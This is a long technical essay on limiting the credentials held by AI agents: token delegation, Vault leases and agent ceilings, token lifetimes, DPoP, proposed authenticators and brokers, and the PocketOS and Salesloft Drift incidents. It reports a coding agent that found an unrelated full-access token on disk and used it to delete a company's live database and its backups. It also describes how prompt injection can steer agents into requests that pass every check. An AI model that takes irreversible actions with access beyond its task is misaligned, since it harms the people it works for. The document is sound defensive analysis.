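The "sub" claim names the developer and the "act" claim names the agent. The last line is the expiry time, 14:05, in seconds since 1970. A service that receives this token can record both names. It could also allow the developer to delete a table but refuse when the agent asks on the developer's behalf. The user's original token can also contain a "may_act" claim that names who is allowed to act for the user, so the authorization server can refuse anyone else.

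If the agent passes the work to another agent, the server can put the first agent's "act" claim inside the second's. Services must base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors only as history.

Token exchange leaves risks if a credential is stolen. The original token stays valid after the exchange, and revoking it doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. The standard also lets an authorization server accept requests from unauthenticated programs, though Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for others.

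South wants agents to use delegation instead of impersonation, because services today often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's. The case for this is strong, but McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token.

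### HashiCorp's published pattern

*Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, by Lynch and Panchal, is a guide to combining delegation with Vault for companies that build a web application around an agent. The agent cannot access the database directly, so it calls a tool server, a separate program that runs queries for it. The two communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The guide describes one way for such a server to log in to the systems behind it, a step that MCP had not yet fully standardized in 2025, according to South.

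In the guide's example, a user named Bob asks the agent to "list all products".

1. Bob signs in. The web application sends him to Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, and receives a JWT with his name and groups. The web application holds this token and passes it to the agent. Vault's audit log has no entry yet, but the web application logs the request under a correlation ID, a label that the later components repeat.

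2. The agent exchanges Bob's token. It validates the token and sends it to Entra ID with the agent's own client ID and client secret. Entra ID returns a delegated token whose audience is the tool server. This token contains Bob's name and groups, and the agent's ID in a claim called "azp", for authorized party. The agent now holds Bob's token, the delegated token and its own client secret. Vault still has nothing to log.

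3. The agent calls the tool server with the delegated token. The tool server validates it and presents it to Vault, which checks its signature, audience and "azp" claim. Vault then matches Bob's groups to its policies and returns a Vault token to the tool server. The audit log records Bob's account name, his policies, the correlation ID, the sender's network address and a hash of the Vault token, a scrambled form that doesn't reveal the original.

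4. The tool server uses the Vault token to request a database login. Vault creates the login and returns a username and password, which the tool server holds. The audit log records the path of the request, the time, the lease ID and hashes of the username and password.

5. The tool server runs the query and returns the list of products. The agent receives the list but never the database password, and writes an answer for Bob. Vault takes no part in the query, so its log doesn't show which rows the tool server read.

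If the database logs its queries, an investigator can later trace a suspicious one back to Bob. The investigator takes the temporary username from the database's log, has Vault hash it, and searches Vault's audit log for the hash. With the shared "staging_app" login, the investigator could not have traced the query beyond the database.

The pattern is a clear improvement on a shared password, but its sample files have several weaknesses. According to the guide, the pattern avoids embedded static secrets, yet the agent proves its identity to Entra ID with a client secret, which is a stored password. This brings back the first-credential problem in the second step. A company could solve it with workload identity, since OAuth also lets programs authenticate with a signed JWT. Kasselman's slides for a standards meeting, *SPIFFE at the BotAuth BoF*, list OAuth secrets among the credentials that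 SPIFFE can replace.

The sample also grants much wider permissions than Bob's request needs. The agent asks Entra ID for permission to read products, but the sample token also permits writing and deleting them. Vault then issues a login from a role called "readwrite", because its policy is based on Bob's group and Bob may change products. The tool server therefore gets a login that can change products, although the request was only to list them. The two token samples may come from different runs, but the log entries for the prompt and the database login share one correlation ID. Vault also has policies specifically for agents, which could narrow this access.

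Another weakness is that the tool server forwards to Vault the same token it received from the agent. It could instead have used the token exchange standard to obtain a new token with Vault as the audience. Auth0, a company that sells login services, warns against forwarding tokens because a service should reject a token meant for another recipient. Vault accepts this one because, in the sample configuration, it is configured to accept tokens whose audience is the tool server. But the agent also has that token, so if it can reach Vault over the network, it could log in and request the database password that the design is supposed to keep from it. A company that uses this pattern should therefore block the agent's network access to Vault.

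The sample log entry identifies Bob and the tool server but not the agent. An investigator has to infer the agent from the Vault role, which accepts tokens from only one agent. The correlation ID helps an investigator follow a request between systems, but the programs write it themselves, so it isn't reliable evidence if one of them is compromised.

### What a lease contains

An operator can use the full lease ID from the audit log to revoke a secret before it expires. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that Vault creates a lease for every dynamic secret, and that the lease records the secret's lifetime. The ID begins with the path of the request, such as `database/creds/readwrite/`, so an operator can also revoke every lease under a path with a single command. This is valuable during a break-in, when nobody has time to find each login separately.

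The lease's duration is how long Vault guarantees that the secret will work. Vault revokes the secret at the end of that time unless the client has renewed the lease. A renewal request specifies a new duration in seconds, counted from the moment of the request, so a client with fifty minutes left that requests ten minutes shortens its lease. Vault may grant a different duration from the one requested, so HashiCorp tells programmers to check the reply.

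A maximum lifetime limits how long the client can keep renewing. After that it has to request a new secret, which adds a new entry to the log. Many programs leave this work to a library. For example, Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* describes a Java library that renews each lease shortly before it expires, for as long as Vault allows.

Each lease also has a parent, the Vault token that the client used to request the secret. When Vault revokes that token, it revokes every lease created with it. A Vault token normally has its own lease, and its expiry has the same effect, so a one-hour database login requested with a ten-minute token ends when the token expires. Whoever holds a 32-day token can keep requesting new one-hour logins for 32 days, so the token's lifetime can matter more than the lifetime of the secrets it obtains.

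### The staging login from request to removal

For the staging job, an engineer first defines a Vault role, which is a template for database logins that can read test results. In PostgreSQL, the database in this example, each login is also called a role.

```sh
vault write database/roles/staging-test-reader \
  db_name="staging" \
  creation_statements="CREATE ROLE \"{{name}}\" WITH LOGIN
      PASSWORD '{{password}}' VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
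    GRANT SELECT ON test_results TO \"{{name}}\";" \
  revocation_statements="REVOKE ALL PRIVILEGES ON test_results
      FROM \"{{name}}\";
    DROP ROLE IF EXISTS \"{{name}}\";" \
  default_ttl="20m" \
  max_ttl="30m"
```

The creation statements produce the login shown earlier in this account of the staging job, with read access to one table. The revocation statements take away that access and delete the login. They follow the form in *Vault secrets in Kubernetes dynamic database credentials* (2026), a tutorial on a personal blog, except that the tutorial's version covers every table in the schema. At 14:00 the tool server requests a login, and Vault fills in the parts in double braces, runs the creation statements and returns something like this:

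```text
lease_id           database/creds/staging-test-reader/2f6a614c
lease_duration     20m
lease_renewable    true
username           agent-7f3a
password           (20 random letters and digits)
```

At 14:15 the agent is still working, and the tool server requests another twenty minutes. That would extend the lease to 14:35, but the role allows a maximum of thirty minutes from the start. Vault therefore extends the lease only to 14:30 and changes the login's expiry time in the database to match. At 14:30 Vault runs the revocation statements, which remove the login.

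If an engineer leaves out the revocation statements, Vault uses generic ones, which HashiCorp warns may not suit a live deployment. Deletion can also fail when a temporary login owns tables it created. In *Vault PostgreSQL revocation fails*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user tried to transfer such tables before deleting the login, but this didn't work in every case. The staging agent can only read, so it should avoid this problem, but an agent that changes a database's structure could run into it.

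The new password can also leak through the database. According to HashiCorp's *PostgreSQL database plugin HTTP API*, Vault by default sends the password to PostgreSQL as plain text, and the password may appear in PostgreSQL's logs. This is a small risk for a login that lasts half an hour, and it is easy to remove by setting Vault to hash the password before sending it.

Temporary logins also have operational drawbacks. The job can't start if Vault is down at 14:00, and each login adds connections to the database. Lynch and Panchal mention a shared login whose password Vault changes on a schedule as an alternative, but several sessions may then use the same login, so the logs may no longer show who did what.

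### Vaults for users' outside accounts

Vault can create a temporary login for the company's own database, but not for Google or Slack. For these services, companies can use a token vault, which stores the refresh tokens the services issue for users' accounts. In Auth0's version, a user connects a Google account once, and Auth0 keeps the resulting tokens. When the agent needs the user's calendar, its application exchanges an Auth0 token for a short-lived Google access token and uses that to call Google. The application never holds Google's refresh token. However, Auth0's sample code makes the exchange with an Auth0 refresh token, so anyone who steals that token and can pass as the application could keep obtaining Google tokens. If the user revokes access, further exchanges fail until the user consents again. Google sets the lifetime of its tokens, and their scope depends on what the application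 requested. For example, Auth0's sample calendar tool only reads events but requests a Google scope that also allows changing them.

### What a vault leaves unsolved

None of these controls makes an agent safe to trust with credentials.

An attacker who steals an agent's identity can use it to get secrets from the vault. Suppose a malicious package runs in the agent's container and reads the Kubernetes token. The package can log in to Vault as the agent, because the token has a valid signature and names the right service account. Vault then issues the package a new database login with its own lease, which looks ordinary in the audit log. The attacker gets only the access that the agent's role allows, and Vault stops issuing logins once the stolen identity expires or an operator revokes it. But Kubernetes tokens last one year by default, so expiry offers little protection if the pod keeps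 running.

An attacker can use prompt injection without stealing credentials. If a planted comment persuades the agent to request data it shouldn't read, every check in HashiCorp's pattern can pass, because the agent's identity and the user's delegation are both real. The vault decides whether to issue a login before the agent writes its queries, so it can't check each one.

A vault helps least when it returns a static key. HashiCorp Vault's key-value store keeps whatever password or API key someone puts in it and issues no lease for it. In the code sample in HashiCorp's Kubernetes manual, a program logs in with its service-account token instead of a stored password, then fetches a stored password from the key-value store. Many outside services offer only long-lived keys, so companies often have no better option. Storing the key in a vault is still better than leaving it in a configuration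 file, because the vault can refuse some requests and log the rest. But if the agent copies the key, the copy will work until someone changes the key at the service that accepts it, even if Vault has revoked the agent's token.

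## Limiting what a credential permits, how long it lasts and who can use it

The harm a copied credential can do depends on what it permits, how long it works, and whether a thief needs anything else to use it. These limits are independent, so a token that expires in a minute may still permit everything its user can do.

### Combining the user's permissions with the agent's

An agent working for someone should have only the permissions that both it and that person hold, and only those the current task needs. It shouldn't get all of that person's permissions, or all the permissions it has when working for other users.

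HashiCorp added a rule of this kind to Vault in 2026. HashiCorp's *Advancing AI agent security in Vault* announced a public preview in June, and the feature became generally available on 1 September in Vault Enterprise 2.1. An administrator first enters the agent in a registry, which links it to one Vault identity and can record its owner and purpose. The agent then gets a JWT from the company's login service and presents it to Vault with each request.

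For a request on a user's behalf, HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* defines the agent's permissions as the overlap of three sets:

- U, what the user's own Vault policies permit
- C, the agent's ceiling, which is the most it may do for any user
- R, what this particular token permits

In set notation, the result is U ∩ C ∩ R, where ∩ means the part the sets have in common. R comes from a claim in the token called `authorization_details`, defined in an OAuth extension named Rich Authorization Requests. For the staging job, the claim might be:

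```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "vault:path_access",
    "path": "database/creds/staging-test-reader",
    "capabilities": ["read"]
  }
]
```

In Vault, reading this path creates a temporary database login. Suppose the developer's permissions and the agent's ceiling each allow three paths, two of which appear in both.

| Vault path | U: developer | C: ceiling | R: token | Result |
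|---|---|---|---|---|
| `database/creds/staging-test-reader` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| `database/creds/staging-readwrite` | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| `database/creds/live-reader` | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| `secrets/search-index-key` | No | Yes | No | Refused |

U ∩ C contains the two staging logins, and R reduces this to the read-only one. If the login service mistakenly added the live database to the token, Vault would still refuse a request for that database because the ceiling doesn't include it. By default, Vault rejects an agent's token that has no `authorization_details` claim. HashiCorp lets operators make the claim optional while they adapt older applications, and a token without it allows everything in U ∩ C. The agent in this example could then obtain a login that lets it change data, though its task is only to read.

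At first, when only selected customers could use the feature, HashiCorp also required the agent's baseline policies, B, to permit the action, so the result was U ∩ B ∩ C ∩ R. B now applies only when the agent acts on its own, and the result is then B ∩ R. Delegated requests go through one less check, but an agent that only works for users can now have an empty baseline. If someone starts such an agent without a user, it can get nothing from Vault. An agent that runs unattended every night has no ceiling, so its administrator needs to write its baseline carefully.

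The ceiling can only take permissions away. According to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, Vault also adds a default ceiling policy that prevents an agent from using its user's permissions to change its own limits. This matters most when the user is an administrator, whose policies may well permit such a change.

These rules fix two weaknesses in the HashiCorp pattern described earlier. With a ceiling or a narrow token, Bob's request to list products would not have produced a login that could change them. Vault's log also now identifies both the user and the agent.

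Vault applies the rule to requests for secrets, not to what each login can do in the database, so a carelessly written role still gives the agent too much access. The JWT can also be reused until it expires, even though Vault evaluates each request separately and keeps no Vault token afterwards. Vault treats any client without a registry entry as an ordinary program, so an agent that logs in under an unregistered identity has no ceiling.

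### What a scope cannot describe

Suppose the developer also asks the agent to email a summary of the test results to a colleague, Priya. The agent needs a token with permission to send email. That permission typically covers any message to any address, so the token would also let the agent send the customer table to a stranger.

The permission is this broad because the user grants it before the message exists. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by properties including the people and programs that delegated it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the context and the origin of the content that prompted it. The permission to "send email" specifies only the operation. The recipient and the text are arguments, which the model writes later, possibly after reading a planted comment.

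Rich Authorization Requests can narrow what a token permits. For example, a token could allow one message, with `priya@example.com` as the only permitted recipient. The mail service would have to parse and enforce those fields, which is an ordinary programming task because the service receives the recipient's address and can compare it with the permitted one.

Limiting a token to a purpose is much harder. The token could include the words "share the test results", but the service has no reliable way to check whether a given message serves that purpose. A message to Priya containing every customer's address would pass the check on recipients. Another language model could compare the message with the stated purpose, but it would also make mistakes and could be misled by hostile text.

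Subramanian and Sengupta propose tokens that contain a purpose, a spending budget and an expiry date. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes these tokens and issues new ones that permit payment. An airline can check the amount and tell a hold from a purchase. It can't check whether the flight suits the holiday, but the user does that by approving the plan.

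Dividing a task into stages like this works well for other jobs too. The staging agent could have read access while it investigates and get permission to push a branch only after the developer has looked at the proposed fix.

Agents can together exceed a budget even when each agent's grant is within it. If the coordinator also gave $1,500 each to its hotel, restaurant and car agents, every grant would be smaller than the user's $5,000, but together they would allow $6,000. A service that checks only whether each grant is narrower than the one above it would accept them all. Similarly, many small permitted reads can add up to a copy of the database. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

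### The Railway token

Even a crude scope would have prevented a 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, which ran on the hosting company Railway, and the backups stored with it.

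According to Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, the agent looked for a token to carry out the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove internet domain names, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting storage volumes. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and that the company would never have stored the token if it had known.

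*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, shows the deletion as one web request with a bearer token and the command `volumeDelete`. Summaries of the post on Plushcap and daily.dev add that the token covered a whole account and that the agent used an older part of the interface. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but this older route did not. Railway recovered the data, extended the delay to all deletions and promised to make it easier to choose a token's scope.

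Both sides therefore accept that the token allowed far more than its purpose required, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Railway's promise about choosing a scope implies that PocketOS could have picked a narrower token, though apparently not easily. Crane's complaint is fair, because someone who creates a token to manage domain names shouldn't have to guess that it can delete a database. But PocketOS left a working credential where an agent could read it, which would have been unwise even if the token could only change domain names.

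If the token had covered only domain names, Railway would have refused the deletion. A ceiling in a vault would not have helped, because the agent never asked a vault for anything. A ceiling limits only the credentials that pass through the vault, so an agent can get around it by using another credential it finds on disk. The 48-hour delay is useful because it makes a deletion reversible whichever credential was used.

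### How much exposure a shorter lifetime removes

An expiry date doesn't limit what a token permits, but it does stop old copies from working. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Artis (2026) estimates how long tokens remain usable after their tasks end. He imagines 100 agents working simultaneously on two-minute tasks, each with a token that lasts 15 minutes, so every token remains valid for 13 minutes longer than needed. With 1,000 cycles a day, he calculates that these periods add up to 21,666 hours a day in which a stolen token would still work.

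The multiplication is correct if each of the 100 agents runs 1,000 tasks:

```text
100 agents x 1,000 tasks x 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes = 21,666 hours
```

But 1,000 two-minute tasks take 2,000 minutes, and a day has only 1,440. An agent working without a break can finish 720. The corrected figure is:

```text
100 agents x 720 tasks x 13 minutes = 936,000 minutes = 15,600 hours
```

Dividing the total hours by 24 gives 650 tokens that are valid but no longer needed at any given moment. If Artis meant 1,000 tasks a day for all the agents together, the total falls to about 217 hours, or nine such tokens at a time.

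The corrected figure still supports his argument that tokens should expire sooner. He proposes a default lifetime of five minutes, which would leave three unused minutes per task.

| Token lifetime | Unused time per task | Unused hours per day | Unneeded valid tokens at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 15,600 | 650 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 3,600 | 150 |
| 2 minutes, the length of the task | None | 0 | 0 |

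Unused hours of validity are a poor measure of danger, though. If each agent kept one token and renewed it all day, almost none would go unused, yet a thief could steal a working token at any time. The measure also leaves out what each token permits.

Artis wants tokens to expire when the task is complete, but nobody knows when that will be at the time a token is issued. The issuer would have to revoke the token early, and services would have to learn of the revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta explain that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if services can verify it entirely offline. If the service checks with a central server each time, revocation works but every request takes longer. They think the delay is usually worth it. Artis promises both to spread a revocation in under 30 seconds and to let services verify offline the chain of grants behind a token. A service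 could do both, but it won't learn of a revocation while it is offline.

Even a short-lived token allows many automated requests. At ten requests a second, a 60-second token allows 600, a five-minute token 3,000 and a one-hour token 36,000. A service may limit the rate, but at PocketOS a single request was enough to cause the damage. Short lifetimes help most against thieves who find a credential some time after it was issued.

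### Long tasks and expired credentials

An agent working for six hours with five-minute tokens needs at least 72 of them. In Artis's design, the agent renews its token before it expires, and the new token cannot have a wider scope than the old one. The issuer logs each renewal and limits how many are allowed, much as Vault sets a maximum lifetime on a lease. If the limit were ten renewals, the six-hour job would stop after 55 minutes, so someone has to estimate how long the work will take, which is difficult with agents.

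Renewal also makes the expiry date a weaker defence. If the issuer requires only the current token to grant a new one, a thief who has the token can renew it as easily as the agent can, up to the limit. The agent should have to prove its identity separately at each renewal, as Artis's agent does with a private key.

Very short token lifetimes make a company more dependent on the issuer. Suppose the issuer fails for ten minutes, and agents renew their tokens only when the tokens expire, at evenly spread times. Every agent with a five-minute token loses access before the issuer recovers, compared with only about a sixth of agents with one-hour tokens. An agent that loses access halfway through a job can leave a database change incomplete or a server partly configured, which may be worse than not starting.

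When a token expires, a conventional program usually stops with an error, but an agent might look for another credential, as Crane says the PocketOS agent did when it needed one. The harness, not the model, should therefore handle renewals, and it should pause the job and tell the user if a renewal fails. The developer's other credentials also need to be out of the agent's reach, or a strict expiry date may lead the agent to use a riskier token.

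The right lifetime depends on the job. For the staging task, twenty minutes with one possible extension is reasonable. A five-minute lifetime would reduce the risk a little more, but the task would then depend on several successful renewals, and only one table of test results is at risk.

### Tokens tied to a key

The other way to make a stolen token less useful is to require proof that the sender also has a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard method for tokens sent in web requests. For the staging job it would work as follows, with the harness as the client:

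1. The harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It asks the authorization server for an access token and attaches a proof, which is a small JWT signed with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the address and type of the request, the time and a unique ID.
3. The authorization server verifies the proof and issues a token tied to that public key, for example by putting a hash of the key in the token.
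4. For each request to the tool server, the harness signs a new proof, which also contains a hash of the access token.
5. The tool server verifies the signature and checks that the key, token, address, request type and time all match. If any of them doesn't, it refuses the request.

The main part of the proof in step 4 might be:

```json
{
  "jti": "7b1f-42c9-a0d3",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://staging-tools.example.com/query",
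  "iat": 1791381660,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

Here "jti" is the unique ID, "htm" the request type, "htu" the address and "iat" the time, 14:01. Someone who copies only the access token from a log can't produce this proof. If they also copy the proof, they can reuse it only for the same type of request to the same address, within the seconds or minutes that the server allows. A server that stores recent IDs can also reject a proof that has already been used.

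A person who controls the client could sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on a bank computer and uses them later at home, outside the bank's controls. To prevent this, a server can require each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. In the staging example, every query goes to the same address, so a proof for reading one test result would look the same as a proof for any other query. The request to delete a volume through Railway's interface also named the operation in its body, so a proof for that interface's address would not show whether the sender meant to change a domain name or delete a database. A valid proof is therefore no evidence that anyone intended the particular action. This is a modest weakness against thieves, because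 the encrypted connection normally stops outsiders from altering a request on its way.

Services also have to support DPoP. Fett and colleagues expect that a service unaware of it would most probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, without requiring proof. DPoP also applies only to OAuth, which many agent tools don't use. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

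Where DPoP works, its protection depends on keeping attackers out of the client. If the private key is an ordinary file next to the token, a thief can copy both. A security chip prevents the key from being copied, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code running in the client can still use it to create signatures while the client is online.

A planted comment can mislead an agent into making a request the attacker wants, without any hostile code. The agent asks the harness to make the request, and the harness signs it as usual. The tool server receives the right token and a fresh proof signed with the right key. DPoP checks that the request came from the right client, so this request passes.

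### The Agent Authenticator proposal

In a paper dated November 2026, Ganesan tries to give agents something like a passkey, the password replacement many people now use on their phones. A passkey is a private key that a device keeps for one website, often in secure hardware. The browser determines which site is requesting the sign-in, so a fake site can't trick the user into signing in to the real one. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey because a person has to confirm each use, for example by touching the device.

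In the proposed design, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The harness identifies the service from the agent's actual connection and passes that information to the Agent Authenticator. A planted instruction can send the agent to an attacker's website, but the agent has no key for that site.

A person must also sign a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that require fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent wants to do something, the process is:

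1. The Agent Authenticator checks the request against the mandate and refuses it if the service or action is missing.
2. If the mandate requires approval for that action, the person receives a summary on their phone and signs it. The signature covers that one action and can't approve another.
3. The Agent Authenticator signs the request, including a counter that must increase each time. If the counter doesn't increase, the service suspects that someone has cloned the key and revokes it.
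4. The service verifies all this and issues a short-lived token that the agent can use only with its key, through DPoP.

The design combines limits on scope, time and possession of a key more fully than DPoP alone. For example, a service could accept a request to publish a software package only from an agent with hardware-protected keys and a person's approval. The program also keeps a signed record of each request it allows or refuses, separate from anything the agent writes.

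Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version of this design and reports no measurements. In his own judgement, it would have blocked three of the five real incidents he considers and contained the other two. In one of the contained cases, from 2025, a malicious issue in a public code repository led an agent to copy data from private repositories into public view. The mandate would have helped by limiting the agent to certain repositories, but the hardware key would have made no difference because the real agent was making the requests.

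Ganesan acknowledges that a misled agent can still misuse any access its mandate grants, such as the staging agent's permission to push to one branch. Approval on the phone could catch this only if the mandate requires it for each push and the person reads what they approve. Ganesan sees a risk of the same approval fatigue that Anthropic suspected among Claude Code's users, and calls for user studies.

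A malicious software package may be a harder problem than the paper suggests. The Agent Authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it started and their descendants, which keeps out unrelated programs on the same laptop. But if the agent itself installs the package, its code would run in a descendant of the agent's process and would seem to pass this check. The code couldn't copy the key, but it might obtain signatures for any action the mandate allows without approval.

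### Which limits would have helped at Salesloft Drift

The 2025 theft of tokens from Drift is a good test of these limits because the attackers used the credentials exactly as bearer tokens allow. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connected it to their accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, and Drift kept the OAuth tokens for those connections.

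Google's investigators reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the attackers used stolen tokens on Salesforce accounts from at least 8 to 18 August. The attackers counted the records in each account and exported large amounts of data, including user lists and support cases. They then searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems, which the investigators consider the main purpose of the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

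Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the company's later account of how the attackers got in. They had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account. They used the chat agent's credentials without going through the agent, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone misled it.

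Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little on their own, because the attackers also had refresh tokens and could presumably obtain new access tokens until 20 August. Salesloft could have made the refresh tokens expire daily, but customers would then have had to reconnect Drift every day, which few would accept for a service that runs unattended.

If the attackers had stolen only access tokens that lasted an hour, they would have had little time to study their targets. Salesforce Ben describes them exploring the system at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, over several days. They returned on 16 August to check the size of the data and took it the next day. But the final export of the support cases took just over three minutes, so an attacker who already knew what to take could have finished well within the hour, or even within Artis's five minutes.

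A narrower scope would have reduced the loss. A customer that used Drift only to record new sales contacts did not need a token that could read support cases. Some customers may have used features that needed this access, and a narrower scope would have helped them less. A narrow limit did contain another part of the same theft. The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail from a very small number of Google accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers could not have reached any account that its owner had not specifically connected to Drift.

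Tying the tokens to a key would probably have helped most, provided that Drift kept the key somewhere the attackers couldn't reach. The investigators list 20 network addresses linked to the theft, 18 of which belong to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Salesforce accepted the tokens from these addresses because a bearer token works from anywhere. If the tokens had been tied to a key, Salesforce would have refused requests from a computer without it.

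This depends on details that Salesloft hasn't made public. The attackers were inside the cloud environment that held the tokens, so they could also have taken the private key if it was an ordinary file there. If the key was in secure hardware, they might still have requested signatures from inside, as Fett and colleagues warn, but they would have had to stay there and risk discovery. DPoP would also not have tied the refresh tokens to the key if Drift was what OAuth calls a confidential client, a program with its own login at the authorization server. The standard relies on that login to protect refresh tokens, so Drift would have had to keep the login from the attackers as well.

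None of these limits on Drift's tokens would have protected the credentials that the attackers found in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no sign of misuse but replaced them all.

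## Whether the agent should hold the secret at all

Scopes, expiry dates and key-bound tokens limit what a thief can do with a copied credential. A company can also keep the credential out of the agent's work environment, so that neither a thief nor a misled agent can copy it from there. The remote service still requires a credential with each request, so something outside the environment has to supply it.

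*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a broker that stands between the agent and the services it uses, and compares three ways for it to handle credentials. The broker can add the real credential to the agent's requests, give the agent a short-lived credential, or give it a long-lived one and revoke it later. Hartman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote the document as an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

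### Three ways to broker a credential

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the failed test and is ready to push its branch to the code host. If the broker works as a proxy, the push goes like this:

1. The agent sends the push to the proxy with a session token that only the proxy accepts.
2. The proxy checks the session token, adds the real credential and forwards the push.
3. The code host checks the real credential and accepts the push, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

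The proxy and the code host handle the real credential, but the agent doesn't. The session token is still a credential, since anyone who copies it and can reach the proxy can send requests with it. The token is much less useful to a thief if the company's network blocks outsiders from reaching the proxy.

If the broker mints (creates) short-lived tokens instead, it contacts the code host before the agent does:

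1. The agent asks the broker for permission to push to one repository.
2. The broker uses a long-lived key to get a token from the code host that covers only that repository and soon expires.
3. The agent receives this token and pushes the branch directly.

Here the agent sees a real credential, but not the long-lived key used to create it. HashiCorp Vault works similarly when it uses its privileged database login to create a temporary one.

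Hartman's last model is for services that offer only long-lived keys, such as an old test-reporting service. The broker gives the agent the key itself so that it can post its results, then revokes the key when the task ends or a time limit passes. The broker, the agent and the service all see the real secret. Hartman advises against this model for new systems because a key that the broker fails to revoke stays valid indefinitely. Each task would also need its own key, because revoking a shared key would cut off every other program that uses it.

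| Model | Added delay | What can fail | Services it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy adds the credential | An extra network hop on every request | The proxy, which stops all requests if it goes down | Services that accept only long-lived keys, and systems where isolation matters most |
| Broker mints a short-lived token | One exchange with the broker for each token | The broker, when an agent next needs a token | Large cloud platforms, GitHub and others that issue short-lived tokens |
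| Agent gets the long-lived key | Little or none after the handover | The revocation, which may not happen | Older services with no alternative |

Hartman's comparison lists no single point of failure for the minting model, which seems too generous. Under his rules an agent can't renew a token, and the broker issues nothing if its policy engine, its vault or its audit log is down. If tokens last sixty seconds, every agent loses access within a minute of such a failure, rather than at once as it would with a proxy.

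### Separating the decision from the delivery

Hartman divides the broker into two programs. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request and never handles a credential. The credential delivery point handles credentials and never decides anything. A request for a short-lived token passes through both:

1. The agent signs a request with its workload identity. The request names the service, the action, the resource and the lifetime it wants, and includes a written justification.
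2. The decision point compares the agent's identity and the requested action with the company's policy and with the agent's usual behaviour.
3. It approves low-risk requests automatically, in under ten milliseconds. It sends riskier ones to a person, and by default refuses them if nobody answers within five minutes. For destructive or administrative actions, the person must also confirm with a passkey or security key.
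4. The decision point signs its approval and sends it to the delivery point, which obtains the token and gives it to the agent.

The decision point ignores the justification, which the broker records for later investigations. This rule is sensible because the model writes the justification, possibly after reading a planted comment. Hartman concludes that misleading justifications pose no remaining risk if developers follow the rule, but in his design the person who approves riskier requests also sees the justification and could still be persuaded by a lie.

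Separating the decision point from the delivery point protects the stored keys better than it protects the services. An attacker who takes over the decision point can't read any keys, but can sign approvals and, with one agent's identity, could collect tokens for almost anything the broker serves. An attacker who takes over the delivery point doesn't need an approval, because that program can already read keys from the vault. Hartman rates this second attack as critical, and concedes that a key must be in the program's memory briefly whenever it mints a token.

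In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman gives an example of what the broker achieves. An agent reads performance metrics from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket in Jira and posts a message in Slack. Without a broker, it holds four long-lived credentials throughout. With one, it gets each credential only when it needs it. If a prompt injection succeeds just after the first step, the attacker has one read-only token that expires within sixty seconds, and the other three credentials don't exist yet. (AWS's shortest lifetime for such tokens is fifteen minutes, so the broker would have to write the sixty-second limit into the token's policy.)

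He is right about a thief who copies the token and leaves. But an attacker who is still steering the agent can have it request the next token, and the broker would probably approve because the agent normally uses all four services.

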